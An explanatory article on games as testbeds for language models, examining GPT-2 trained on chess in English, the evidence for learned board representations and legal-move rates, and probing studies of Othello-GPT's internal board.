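# Games as a testbed for language models: what rule-governed play can and cannot measure

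## Why a game is a controlled place to test a language model

Researchers have tested computers on games since the 1950s, starting with chess, then Go and poker, and most recently Pokémon. These tests usually measured how well the machine played. With language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers also use games in another way. They train a model on records of a game and test how accurately it has learned the board, the pieces and which moves are allowed. Whether the model would win is secondary. Games suit this purpose because their rules are written down in full, so a short program can check whether each move in the model's output is legal.

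In *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020) made an early case for testing language models on games. They wanted a tool for sociology. A model trained on what people write might serve as a record of what people believe, which a researcher could question as often as needed. Before relying on this method, they had to try it on a subject where they already knew the answers, so they chose chess and trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on games described in English.

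### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) makes each square of the chessboard one token, so the move e2e4 (from e2 to e4) takes two. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate rule then picks one. The greedy rule takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from only the most probable few. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. With sampling, two runs from the same opening words (the prompt) can diverge within a sentence, unless both start from the same random seed.

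Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower body of text. A model that used to produce general English produces mostly descriptions of chess games after it is fine-tuned on them.

No one can look up a fact in a language model, because what it has absorbed is spread across its numerical weights, 117 million of them in the smallest GPT-2. Researchers have to infer the model's encoding of a subject from its output or its internal activity. To judge that encoding, they also need a ground truth, a known correct answer to compare it with, which is hard to find for ordinary text. When Feldman and Bucchiarone gave a larger GPT-2 the words "The prisoner was", about 40 to 50 per cent of the continuations involved torture. They took this to imply that a thorough search of online writing about prisoners would find a strong link between prison and torture. They may be right, but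 GPT-2's training text came from millions of web pages, and they call a quantitative check on that scale impractical. If someone did the count and got 10 per cent, the mismatch could come from the model, the sampling or the wording of the prompt. Even a perfect match would concern only what people write about prisons, not what happens in them.

### A game, defined

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, represent a game as a set of states, a set of actions, rules that fix which actions are valid and where they lead, and one or more goal functions that turn states into rewards. With a little relabelling this gives four parts:

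- a set of states, one of them the starting state, where a state is everything about the current position that determines which moves are legal next;
- for each state *s*, a set *W*(*s*) of legal moves;
- a transition rule, which takes a state *s* and a move from *W*(*s*) and gives the next state;
- an outcome for each state in which play stops: a win for one side or a draw.

Feldman and Bucchiarone use the phrase "play space" for the territory that such rules lay out, all the positions and moves they allow. (Dice or hidden cards complicate the transition rule, but the scheme survives.)

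Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through. Each of the nine squares can hold X, O or nothing, which gives 19,683 arrangements, but only 5,478 of them can arise in play if X moves first. In the example game below, the squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. X takes the centre and wins on a diagonal.

| Moves so far | To move | *W*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| none | X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
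| 5 | O | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 1 3 | O | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 1 3 9 | X | 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 5 1 3 9 7 | nobody | empty: X holds 3, 5 and 7 |

A checking program replays the moves from the empty board, computes the set *W*(*s*) for the position it reaches, and checks whether the model's next move is in that set. Suppose the model has received 5 1 3. If it continues with 1, the program reports an illegal move, because O already occupies that square. If it continues with 9, the program accepts the move, although it is a blunder because O had to block on 7. If the model has instead received the whole game, 5 1 3 9 7, and continues with 2, the move is illegal because the game is over, even though square 2 is empty. A model that tracked only the empty squares would make this last mistake but never the first, so the pattern of errors gives some evidence about the encoding. The checker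 has to be as strict as the rules. A chess checker that checks only whether a rook moved in a straight line will accept a move in which the rook jumps over a pawn.

The model, unlike the checker, receives only the list of moves. Balogh and Jelasity therefore define *W* on sequences of moves, as the set of valid continuations, and treat the state as hidden. In chess, the hidden state includes more than the current positions of the pieces. For example, a king that has moved earlier can no longer castle. If a model keeps some internal representation of the states and of how moves change them, that representation is its world model. Ordinary training does not directly require one. It does not even distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare in the strong players' games that a model trains on.

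In longer games, or games on a screen, the model also needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The score then reflects both the model and the harness.

### Rules that make the game they govern

Philosophers have an account of why *W*(*s*) leaves so little room for dispute. In *Constitutive Rules* (published in Argumenta's 2018 issue *The Background of Constitutive Rules*), Searle separates regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, from constitutive rules, which make a new form of behaviour possible. In his example, people would still drive without a rule about keeping right, but there would be no chess without rules such as the one that the king moves one square at a time. Constitutive rules typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king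 but not for a knight. The issue's editors point out that the Polish legal philosopher Czesław Znamierowski had said much the same in 1924, forty years before Searle made the idea well known.

Rules of this sort are not quite enough for a game, which also needs an aim. The same editors retell a thought experiment by Hubert Schwyzer, in which a priest performs chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. The moves follow every rule and white may checkmate black, but nobody wins or loses. Suits (1973) lists four elements of a game: a goal, means of reaching it, rules, and the lusory attitude (from the Latin for game), which is the player's acceptance of the rules so that the activity can take place. Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole and agree to use a club, even though there are easier ways to get it there.

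*Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* argues that people can play a game without freely accepting its rules, because it is enough for somebody to put the rules in force for them. Reiland's example is the Netflix series, whose contestants are certainly playing even though they do so on pain of death. In an experiment on a language model, the experimenter puts the rules in force, so we may not need to look for an attitude of acceptance in a neural network. Reiland also holds that a player can break a rule and still be playing, whereas Searle thinks that someone who ignores enough of the rules of chess is not playing chess. Researchers who count a model's illegal chess moves as errors implicitly side with Reiland.

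The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga adds the idea of a boundary in *Homo Ludens* (1938). He writes that all play happens inside a playground marked off beforehand, and he counts the card table, the stage and the court of justice as playgrounds, temporary worlds within the ordinary one (reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Johan Huizinga on finding order in the playground*). Inside the playground, the rules are "absolutely binding" (quoted in Labaree, 2021, *Johan Huizinga on the Centrality of Play*). The boundary is convenient for an experimenter because nothing outside the board affects whether a bishop may move to c4.

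Feldman and Bucchiarone argue that the rules of chess, because people made them, are "agreed-upon beliefs" about how people structure and play the game, rather than facts. This matters to their argument because, if chess consists of shared belief, a model that captures chess has captured a small piece of shared belief, and models might later capture larger pieces.

The rules of chess are what Searle calls institutional facts, which depend on people accepting them. Brute facts, such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, would hold if there were no people. It is an institutional fact that a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and anyone who denies it is mistaken. Agreement can change a rule of chess, and Ridge's *Individuating games* (2020) recalls the reform that let a pawn advance two squares on its first move. But while a rule is in force, a player who breaks it by sliding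 a bishop along a file is wrong, not expressing a minority opinion about chess. This helps the case for games as tests, because an answer key needs statements that are true or false. The comparison with belief in general is limited, however, because people can make it true that bishops move diagonally by agreeing on it, but they cannot make a medicine work that way.

### The argument and its two conclusions

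The case for games, put together from these pieces, rests on four premises.

1. The moves are bounded. In every state the rules allow a definite set of moves and exclude the rest.
2. The answer key is complete. A program can work out the state and its legal moves after any legal sequence, including sequences that no one has ever played.
3. People have recorded their play in bulk. Feldman and Bucchiarone downloaded about 23,000 chess games from one website; Balogh and Jelasity trained models on 16 million human games from another.
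4. Few rules yield complex play. Chess allows 20 first moves, but 197,281 different sequences once each side has moved twice, and nearly five million one move later.

The fourth premise, complexity, keeps the test from being trivial. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and a model could in principle memorize them all. In chess, it will soon meet a position that was not in its training data. Complexity also produces emergent behaviour, which means patterns that no single rule specifies. For example, strong chess players fight for the centre of the board, although no rule requires this. Such habits are closer than the rules to what a sociologist would like to find.

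*Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) discusses, for language research in general, how well a game environment matches its original. A program can fully reproduce chess or Go, but a simulated house, seen by someone walking through it, can only approximate a real one. The bulk records described in the third premise carry a risk of contamination, meaning that the test, or something close to it, is in the training data. An experimenter can address this by inventing a new game. For example, Collins and colleagues use 121 grid games that are variants of tic-tac-toe, most of which had never appeared in public.

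Two conclusions follow, or are meant to.

(a) Inside the game, researchers can measure how faithfully a model encodes a space that people made.

Once a method has been shown to work on the game, it can be trusted on human data that has no rulebook, such as social media posts.

Conclusion (a) requires only the four premises and a model to test. Conclusion (b) also requires a claim of external validity, that a result from the experiment holds outside it, because all four premises are about games. In (b) the game is a proxy, measured in place of what researchers want to know. Schlangen describes the assumption behind such steps as one of separability, meaning that competence in the world at large divides into parts that researchers can study one by one and later combine. Feldman and Bucchiarone expect the results on chess to extend beyond the game. They write that these results "should be more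 broadly applicable", and they describe the analysis of social media as the technique's long-term purpose.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have supported claims of type (a) with evidence of very unequal strength. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. Human-like move frequencies: pawns, rooks and the rest move about as often in the model's games as in people's.
2. Legal moves: the moves that the model produces nearly always belong to *W*(*s*).
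3. A readable internal board: the position can be recovered from the network's internal activity.
4. A board the model uses: a change to that internal board changes the predicted moves to match.
5. No illegal move under any legal sequence.

A weighted six-sided die would achieve the first. For the third, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and labels each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour. A successful probe shows that this information is present, but not that the model uses it to make predictions. In most of the 24 chess models they trained, Balogh and Jelasity found no causal link between the information and the predictions.

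The last item on the list is soundness. A model is sound if, after every legal sequence *s* that leaves some legal move, the move *m*(*s*) that it produces with its picking rule belongs to *W*(*s*). It need not be able to produce every legal move, so a model that always opened with the same pawn could still be sound. Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness because earlier theoretical work had shown that no learner can recover a whole language exactly from samples alone, even for simple formal languages, while learning to produce only valid sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

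A computer could check whether a model ever makes an illegal move in tic-tac-toe by trying all 294,778 unfinished sequences. Chess has far too many sequences for that, so testers look for a single counterexample instead. Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that make only legal moves, chosen to lead the model into an illegal one. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data had made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time, but the opponents led all 24 models tested into illegal moves.

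## GPT-2 trained on chess games told in English

A hobby project had trained GPT-2 on chess before Feldman and Bucchiarone did. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) described how the model learned from games in ordinary chess notation and then played against people. One reader who tried it thought that it stayed competitive by memorizing common lines. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, did better against it than he had expected. Another participant suggested that Alexander was such a weak player that his moves were unlike anything in the model's training data.

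Feldman and Bucchiarone cite this project as a precursor, but they were testing a way to question a body of text, which did not require a strong opponent. They therefore turned the games into prose.

### Turning games into sentences

In chess notation, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, and the reader has to know the position to work out which knight moved and from where. Feldman and Bucchiarone took about 23,000 games from The Week in Chess, a website that collects tournament games, and used a script to convert the notation into English. The sentences name the player, the piece and the squares, in the style of "White moves knight from g1 to f3". The script produced 820,208 lines, about 36 per game, and the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them.

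Rabii and Cook (2021) made a similar choice for a much simpler method in *Revealing Game Dynamics via Word Embeddings of Gameplay Data*. They applied Word2Vec to 250,000 games from the chess site Lichess. Word2Vec gives each word a short list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Raw notation gave poor results, so they wrote out every turn in full, with the piece, its starting and ending squares, and any capture.

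Naming both squares makes the learning problem easier. There are 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a different destination. The table shows how many of these moves each piece can make on an otherwise empty board, excluding castling.

| Piece | Pairs of squares that fit | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1,456 | 36.1% |
| Rook | 896 | 22.2% |
| Bishop | 560 | 13.9% |
| King | 420 | 10.4% |
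| Knight | 336 | 8.3% |
| Pawn (one colour) | 140 | 3.5% |

This comes to 3,948 combinations of a piece and two squares, counting white and black pawns separately. The training text had more than 200 lines for each of them. A model could therefore learn how the pieces move as a list of facts such as "bishop, c1, g5", without following any game from start to finish. This possibility matters for almost everything Feldman and Bucchiarone went on to measure.

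### Prompts as agents

After training, the researchers wrote eight prompts, such as "In move 20", and repeatedly sampled the model's continuations of them. A parser then extracted the moves from the output, recording each piece and the squares it moved from and to.

Feldman and Bucchiarone treat the prompts as "agents" that they launch into the model. They borrowed the term from agent-based simulation, in which a programmer gives many simulated individuals a few simple rules, puts them in an environment and watches for emergent behaviour, such as birds flocking. Today "agent" usually means a model that uses tools to carry out a task.

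They also borrowed from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who described an ant walking across a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant itself may be following very simple rules. Most of the complexity in the path comes from the pebbles and ridges that it has to get around. Feldman and Bucchiarone put the idea in a formula:

Behavior ≈ f(Rules | Environment)

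An agent's rules and environment roughly determine its behaviour. A simulation starts with known rules and a known environment and produces the behaviour. Feldman and Bucchiarone reasoned in reverse. If the rules are simple and the behaviour is recorded, an observer can infer the environment, much as someone could sketch a beach from the tracks of many ants alone. In their experiment, the prompt sets the agent's starting place and direction, the generated text is the record of its behaviour, and the environment is whatever the model has learned about chess.

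A kink in an ant's track across a beach might come from a pebble or a stumble, and an observer can separate the two causes by watching the same ant on a flat floor. GPT-2's knowledge of the board can't be separated from its choice of moves in this way, because the same weights store what the model has learned about the board and choose the next word. An illegal move could mean that the model represents the board incorrectly, or that it represents the board correctly but fails to use that information.

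### Human-like play and illegal moves

Feldman and Bucchiarone first compared how often people and the model moved each type of piece. Pawn moves made up 26.2 per cent of the moves in the human games and 32.9 per cent in the model's output. Across all six types, the two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.978, and Feldman and Bucchiarone concluded that the model's pattern of play was substantially similar to the human one.

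In the second comparison, with the rules of chess, 0.32 per cent of the model's moves were illegal. The rate was higher for queen moves, at 2.04 per cent, even though the queen has more legal moves than any other piece.

Feldman and Bucchiarone then repeated the training with less text. The illegal moves rose steeply.

| Model | Moves counted | Illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | all pieces | 0.32% |
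| Main experiment | queen | 2.04% |
| Comparison of training sets, most text | average | 0.47% |
| Comparison of training sets, least text | average | 22.00% |
| Comparison of training sets, worst piece | bishop | 63.13% |

(The 0.47 per cent is probably higher than the 0.32 because it gives each type of piece equal weight, and queens, with their high error rate, move less often than pawns.)

Picking two squares at random would give an illegal bishop move about 86 per cent of the time. The model's bishop moves were illegal 63.13 per cent of the time, so it had learned rather little about bishops. Bishops may be hard because of how the squares are named. A rook moving from e2 lands on a square with an e or a 2 in its name, and a language model is good at repeating a character. A bishop has to change the letter and the number by the same amount. This explanation is a guess, but it could be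 tested by renaming the squares at random and training again.

The more important finding is that a model whose moves were illegal more than a fifth of the time still moved pawns, knights and the other pieces about as often as people do. Choosing pieces at random with the right weights would also produce human-like shares of moves by piece, and learning those weights takes far fewer examples than learning where a bishop on c1 can go. So the first of the two comparisons is almost no evidence of whether the model has learned the game. A researcher who had only the shares could not have told the good model from the bad one, which is a problem because the method is meant for subjects that have no answer key.

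### Drawing the board from the moves

Feldman and Bucchiarone also tried to recover the board's layout. Nothing in the training text states that a1 is next to a2. They made a graph with squares as nodes and the moves in the model's output as edges.

Such a graph is tangled because queens, rooks and bishops can cross the whole board in one move. Of the 2,016 possible pairs of squares, 896 are a single move apart for some piece. To find the local structure, the researchers filtered the graph by cycles of three edges, such as a1 to a2, a2 to b2, and b2 back to a1. They then drew it with a force-directed layout program, which treats every edge as a spring and makes all the nodes repel one another. The program starts from an arbitrary arrangement and moves the nodes until the forces balance, so nodes with many shared connections end up close together. It receives no coordinates and does not use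 the names of the squares.

The squares formed an arrangement that Feldman and Bucchiarone recognized as a chessboard. They traced two routes across it between opposite corners, from a1 to h8. The coarse route takes a few long moves, and the granular one passes through squares that lie close together. On a real board, a bishop could cover the distance in one move, while a king would need seven. They concluded that the model had an accurate internal representation of the board, which one could use to plot legal paths.

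### What a correlation over six pieces shows

The correlation of 0.978 is based on only six pairs of numbers, and the pair for pawns dominates. Pawns move often in both lists, and a single point far from the others can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Without pawns, the correlation for the remaining five pieces is about 0.86, which, with so few points, just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

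Correlation also ignores differences that matter here, because it measures only whether two lists rise and fall together. It would still be perfect if the model exaggerated every departure from the average by half. The plain difference in shares is more informative. The model's pawn share is 6.7 percentage points too high, so at least 6.7 of every 100 model moves would have to switch from pawns to other pieces for the two records to match.

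Feldman and Bucchiarone also reported a chi-square test. For each type of piece, the test squares the gap between the observed count and the count expected if both records came from the same source, then divides the result by the expected count. It adds these values together, and a large total means the gaps are too big to be due to chance. Read as a standard test of homogeneity, their result would show that the two distributions differ, which is the opposite of what they wanted to establish. This is unsurprising because, if we take the human shares as exact and the moves as independent, the gap in pawn moves alone would be enough to show a difference with fewer than 500 moves from the model.

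A statistically significant difference can still be small, and with enough moves even two collections of human games would differ significantly. It would have been more useful to know how much human records differ from one another. Rabii and Cook made this kind of comparison with Word2Vec models, training one on 10,000 tournament games and two more on separate batches of 10,000 Lichess games. The tournament model differed more from each Lichess model than the Lichess models differed from each other. A similar comparison for GPT-2 would show whether two groups of human players can differ by as much as 6.7 points.

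The prompts may account for some of the gap. Players move their pawns a lot in the opening and their kings more in the endgame, so the shares depend on which part of the game a sample comes from, and eight prompts do not sample a game evenly. A fair comparison would set the model's continuations of "In move 20" against what people played around their twentieth move. That comparison might make the model look better than the published figures do.

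Even a perfect match on six shares would leave most of the behaviour unexamined. Kapicioglu, Iqbal and colleagues (2020), in *Chess2vec*, used a much finer description, counting how often each white piece made each of 4,096 moves, one for every combination of starting square and destination. They took 881,779 moves by White from games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself and White won. They applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table. Pieces of the same type came out close together, although the technique had no information about types. One of the patterns separated the two bishops, because one moves only on dark squares and the other only on light ones.

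A comparison at this level would have been a real test of GPT-2. A model that illegally moved its bishops to a square of the other colour on every move could still match the human shares exactly, but the finer table would show the error.

### Legality without a position

The illegal-move rate is better evidence than the shares, but it cannot fully measure legality because a prompt such as "In move 20" supplies no position. The model has not received moves 1 to 19, and there was no actual game in which they were played. If the output moves a rook from a1 to d1, there is no fact about whether a knight on b1 blocks it.

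The test can check only how each type of piece moves. The model fails this weaker test on 0.32 per cent of moves, and its failure rate in complete games could be much higher. Later experiments with chess in move notation give the model the whole game so far and check its reply against the full position.

Feldman and Bucchiarone's output would have allowed a little more testing. When a continuation runs to several moves, the moves have to be consistent with each other. For example, if a white knight moves from g1 to f3, no white knight can leave g1 again until one has returned there. Checking for contradictions of this sort would have given some evidence on whether the model was following a game or producing unrelated sentences about chess.

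The significance of a low error rate also depends on how often a random guess would be right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, any column with room is a legal choice, and play continues until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, without tracking the discs, will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

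Chess, even reduced to how the pieces move, is much harder to get right by chance. A random pair of squares would be wrong more than half the time for every type of piece, and about 92 per cent of the time for knights. GPT-2's error rate was 0.32 per cent, so it had clearly learned something. But a table of the 3,948 permitted combinations would make no errors. Drawing moves from it in proportion to how often people played them in the training games would also reproduce the human shares, apart from sampling noise, and all the edges of the graph. The table would not represent positions, turns or games, yet the experiment cannot distinguish GPT-2 from a slightly inaccurate copy of it.

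The results are weak evidence that the model understands chess. But Feldman and Bucchiarone wanted to know whether a model gives back what is in its training text, and a model that copies the table succeeds by that standard. The table is therefore the right baseline for the model, but they did not make one.

### A map with nothing beside it

The map has the same weakness. Feldman and Bucchiarone judged it by eye and did not show a map made directly from the training games by the same procedure, so a reader cannot tell how much of the picture comes from the model and how much from the filter and the layout program.

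A filter that kept every edge belonging to a cycle of three would remove nothing from a graph of every move the pieces can make. Even the long edge from a1 to a8 is part of such a cycle, through a4, because a rook can move between any two of these squares. The filter's effect therefore depends on which moves are in the sample, and a sample of human games might give a clearer or more confused board than the model's output.

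A larger sample could also make the map worse by adding false edges, unless the procedure takes account of how often each edge occurs. The sample soon contains all 896 true connections, and more output only repeats them. About 32 in every 10,000 moves are still illegal, however, and many of these join squares that no piece can connect.

Vafa and colleagues later ran the missing comparison on another subject. They trained models built like GPT-2 on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The turn a model rated most likely was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. A model trained on random routes then generated trips between 6,400 pairs of intersections, and a program reconstructed a street map from those trips. The same program also made a map from correct routes and another from correct routes to which the researchers had added errors at the model's rate.

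The correct routes produced the correct map, and the routes with added errors produced one fairly close to it. The map from the model's routes had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The model's routes had the same error rate as the routes with added errors, so occasional mistakes could not explain the difference between their maps. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

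The equivalent for chess would be to compare a map from the 23,000 games, a map from the same games with 0.32 per cent of the moves replaced by illegal ones, and the map from GPT-2. If all three looked alike, Feldman and Bucchiarone's claim that the output contains the board would be well supported.

The Manhattan case has since become a warning about reconstructing the environment from a model's behaviour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the model whose behaviour had produced the bad map, and found a good map there. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could detect from this activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, that the taxi was there. They also edited the activity to represent a different intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model then chose the turn that led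 from that intersection to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials.

The model's internal map was sound, and its illegal turns came mainly from losing track of its position. This happened especially when it was deep into a trip and still far from the destination, which had almost never happened in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

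A count of legal moves can also miss errors. The network stores intersections that allow the same turns close together, and it often mistakes one for another but still produces a legal turn. As Beckmann and colleagues put it, behaviour "underdetermines the mechanisms" behind it. A good map drawn from a model's output shows only that the information is somewhere in the system. Feldman and Bucchiarone's talk of an accurate internal representation implies that the model also contains something like a map.

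### Measuring a map

Resemblance can be measured instead of judged by eye. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) has a similar picture, from a model trained on the board game Othello. The researchers derived a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the plotted lists looked like a bent board. They then measured the resemblance in two ways.

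The first measure compares each square's neighbours on the board with the squares nearest to it in the model. Lee and colleagues took as many of these nearest squares as the square has neighbours, three for a corner and eight for a square in the middle, and checked how many were true neighbours. About 60 per cent were, and most of the rest lay on the same row, column or diagonal.

The second measure covers all 2,016 pairs of squares. Lee and colleagues calculated that the number of rows and columns separating two squares accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in their similarity. This figure is hard to interpret alone, so they ran two controls. Keeping the same board positions but replacing the model's activity with random codes gave 24 per cent, and using boards with randomly coloured pieces gave 3 per cent. Nearly half of the original figure could therefore have come from the method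 and the statistics of the game rather than the model.

Both measures would work on the 2020 chess map, since a force-directed layout also gives each square a position. The natural control would be a layout of the table of training moves. A second control could use moves between random squares, with each piece making the correct share of the moves.

Simple methods can get a surprising amount out of game records, which is another reason to insist on controls. Rabii and Cook trained a Word2Vec model in about 2,000 seconds on a single thread of a laptop-class processor, then measured how close each piece's word lay to the word "Checkmate". The order was queen, rook, king, bishop, knight, pawn, which agrees with the values that chess experts give the pieces. They also found that checkmate was closer to the right-hand half of the board, as White sees it, than to the left. They had expected the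 board to be roughly symmetrical, so they looked for other evidence. Separate tallies of millions of games showed the same asymmetry, perhaps because most players castle on that side. If a method this small can recover piece values and a difference between the two halves of the board, a map from GPT-2 has to be compared with what such a method would produce before it can count as evidence of anything special about language models.

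### What is left, and how to make it stronger

The work still supports three conclusions. A small language model learned how chess pieces move from English sentences, without a board or a rulebook, and nearly all its moves followed those patterns. The researchers could extract this knowledge by sampling text from the model and parsing it, which is the part of the method they hoped to use elsewhere. The comparison of training sets shows that the illegal-move rate depends strongly on the amount of text, so it does track how well the model has learned.

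A stronger version of the experiment could use the same games and the same GPT-2. It would give the model real openings from games it had not trained on, so that the legality of every reply could be checked against a known position. It would compare moves by square as well as by piece, at the same stage of the game, and report the size of the differences next to the differences between groups of human players. It would also train the model several times. Rabii and Cook repeated their training with ten random seeds, on a tenth of their data, and got the same order of pieces in seven runs. In the other three, the king and the rook changed places. Feldman and Bucchiarone report only single figures for each model, so we can't tell how much of the queen's 2.04 per cent is due to chance.

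GPT-2 was also trained on a lot of web text before these games, some of it probably about chess. Training the same network from scratch on only the 23,000 games would show whether they alone account for the result. The high error rate after training on little game text suggests that the earlier training did not contribute much, but this evidence is indirect.

GPT-2 had probably seen almost every move that it later produced, because the training text has so many lines for each possible move. The most useful addition would therefore be a test on a move withheld from training. For example, the script could delete every sentence in which a bishop goes from c1 to g5 and keep all the other bishop moves. A model that had only memorized a list would never make the deleted move, while one that had learned the diagonal as a pattern would make it about as often as people do. The researchers could check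 that rate against the sentences they had removed.

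## Othello: finding the board inside the network

The chess experiment left open whether GPT-2 tracked the position or had only learned which moves each piece can make. From 2022, researchers studied the same question by examining the internals of networks trained on Othello, which has one kind of piece and simpler rules than chess. Most of this work concerns a single small model, Othello-GPT.

### The rules and one flip

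Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

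In the Othello-GPT studies, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. White starts on D5 and E4, black on D4 and E5. Suppose black opens with C5, just above D5. White's disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has only E4 left and can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If white plays C6, the disc on D5 lies on a diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns white again. If white plays C4 or E6, it stays black. The disc on D5 can therefore change colour twice in the first two moves without either player placing a disc there.

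Black has four opening moves, and white has three replies to each. By the tenth move there are about 24.6 million possible sequences, and most games last 60 moves. Othello-GPT's larger training set contained 20 million games, too few to cover even every ten-move sequence, so the network could not have memorized the whole game tree.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT from scratch. The model follows GPT-2's general design and has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The training data didn't include the board, the colours or the rules, or anything to indicate that C4 is next to B4.

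The researchers trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. The network learned the rules better from random games partly because there were so many of them and they included the bad but legal moves that strong players avoid.

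To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The network therefore can't have relied on memorizing whole games, but it could still have relied on a large stock of short patterns, because a line of three discs looks the same whatever the opening was.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

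After each move, every layer of the network holds a list of 512 numbers, called its activity. A probe uses this list to label one square. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe first computes a set of weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, then takes weighted sums of the results. This extra stage lets it respond to combinations, such as one number being high while another is low.

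Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their best linear probes mislabelled 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27.6 per cent for probes on the same layer of an untrained network. Nonlinear probes mislabelled only 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the untrained network.

A short program can work out the board from the moves, so a strong probe might do the same. If the network's activity held the list of moves in a convenient form, the probe might carry out the flips itself, and its accuracy would not show that the network had computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this caution about the nonlinear probes. The same kind of probe could not work out the board from an untrained network's activity, which is partial evidence against this explanation. But an untrained network may scramble the moves too badly for any small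 probe to use, while training may have put them in a form that such a probe can use.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, include this caution in their definition of a world model. A network contains one only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state of the world from the network's activity. The state counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read it from the input, and as emergent only if such a function cannot read it from the output. It is causal if it helps determine what the network produces.

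### Mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes using these labels recovered the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent using black and white.

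The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on two facts at once:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black |
| Black | opponent | white |
| White | player to move | white |
| White | opponent | black |

A weighted sum cannot work out a disc's color from whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. If "mine" adds to the score for black when black is to move, the same weight also adds to it when white is to move, when it should subtract. A nonlinear probe can make this conversion. The original nonlinear probes were therefore probably doing some computation of their own, but much of it was this small conversion rather than working out the flips.

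In hindsight the network's coding is natural because the rules are the same for both players. Coding discs as mine or yours lets the network use one set of rules instead of separate sets for black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier moves to the current one, draw only on every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

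### How much of the board is obvious from the moves

Some of the board is easy to guess without working out any flips. A square outside the centre is empty if its token has not appeared, and a disc that a player has just placed still has its original colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well such clues predict the board by training classifiers on a summary of the moves. For each square, the summary records whether a player has placed a disc there, which player, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

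The accuracy of these classifiers is the floor. The ceiling is a perfect score, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and expresses a probe's result as the share of it that the probe recovers:

share = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share recovered | Nonlinear probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
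| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.98 | 92% |

(Garg calculated the shares before rounding the accuracies.) In the same 1,000 random games, the network's top prediction was a legal move 99.94 per cent of the time.

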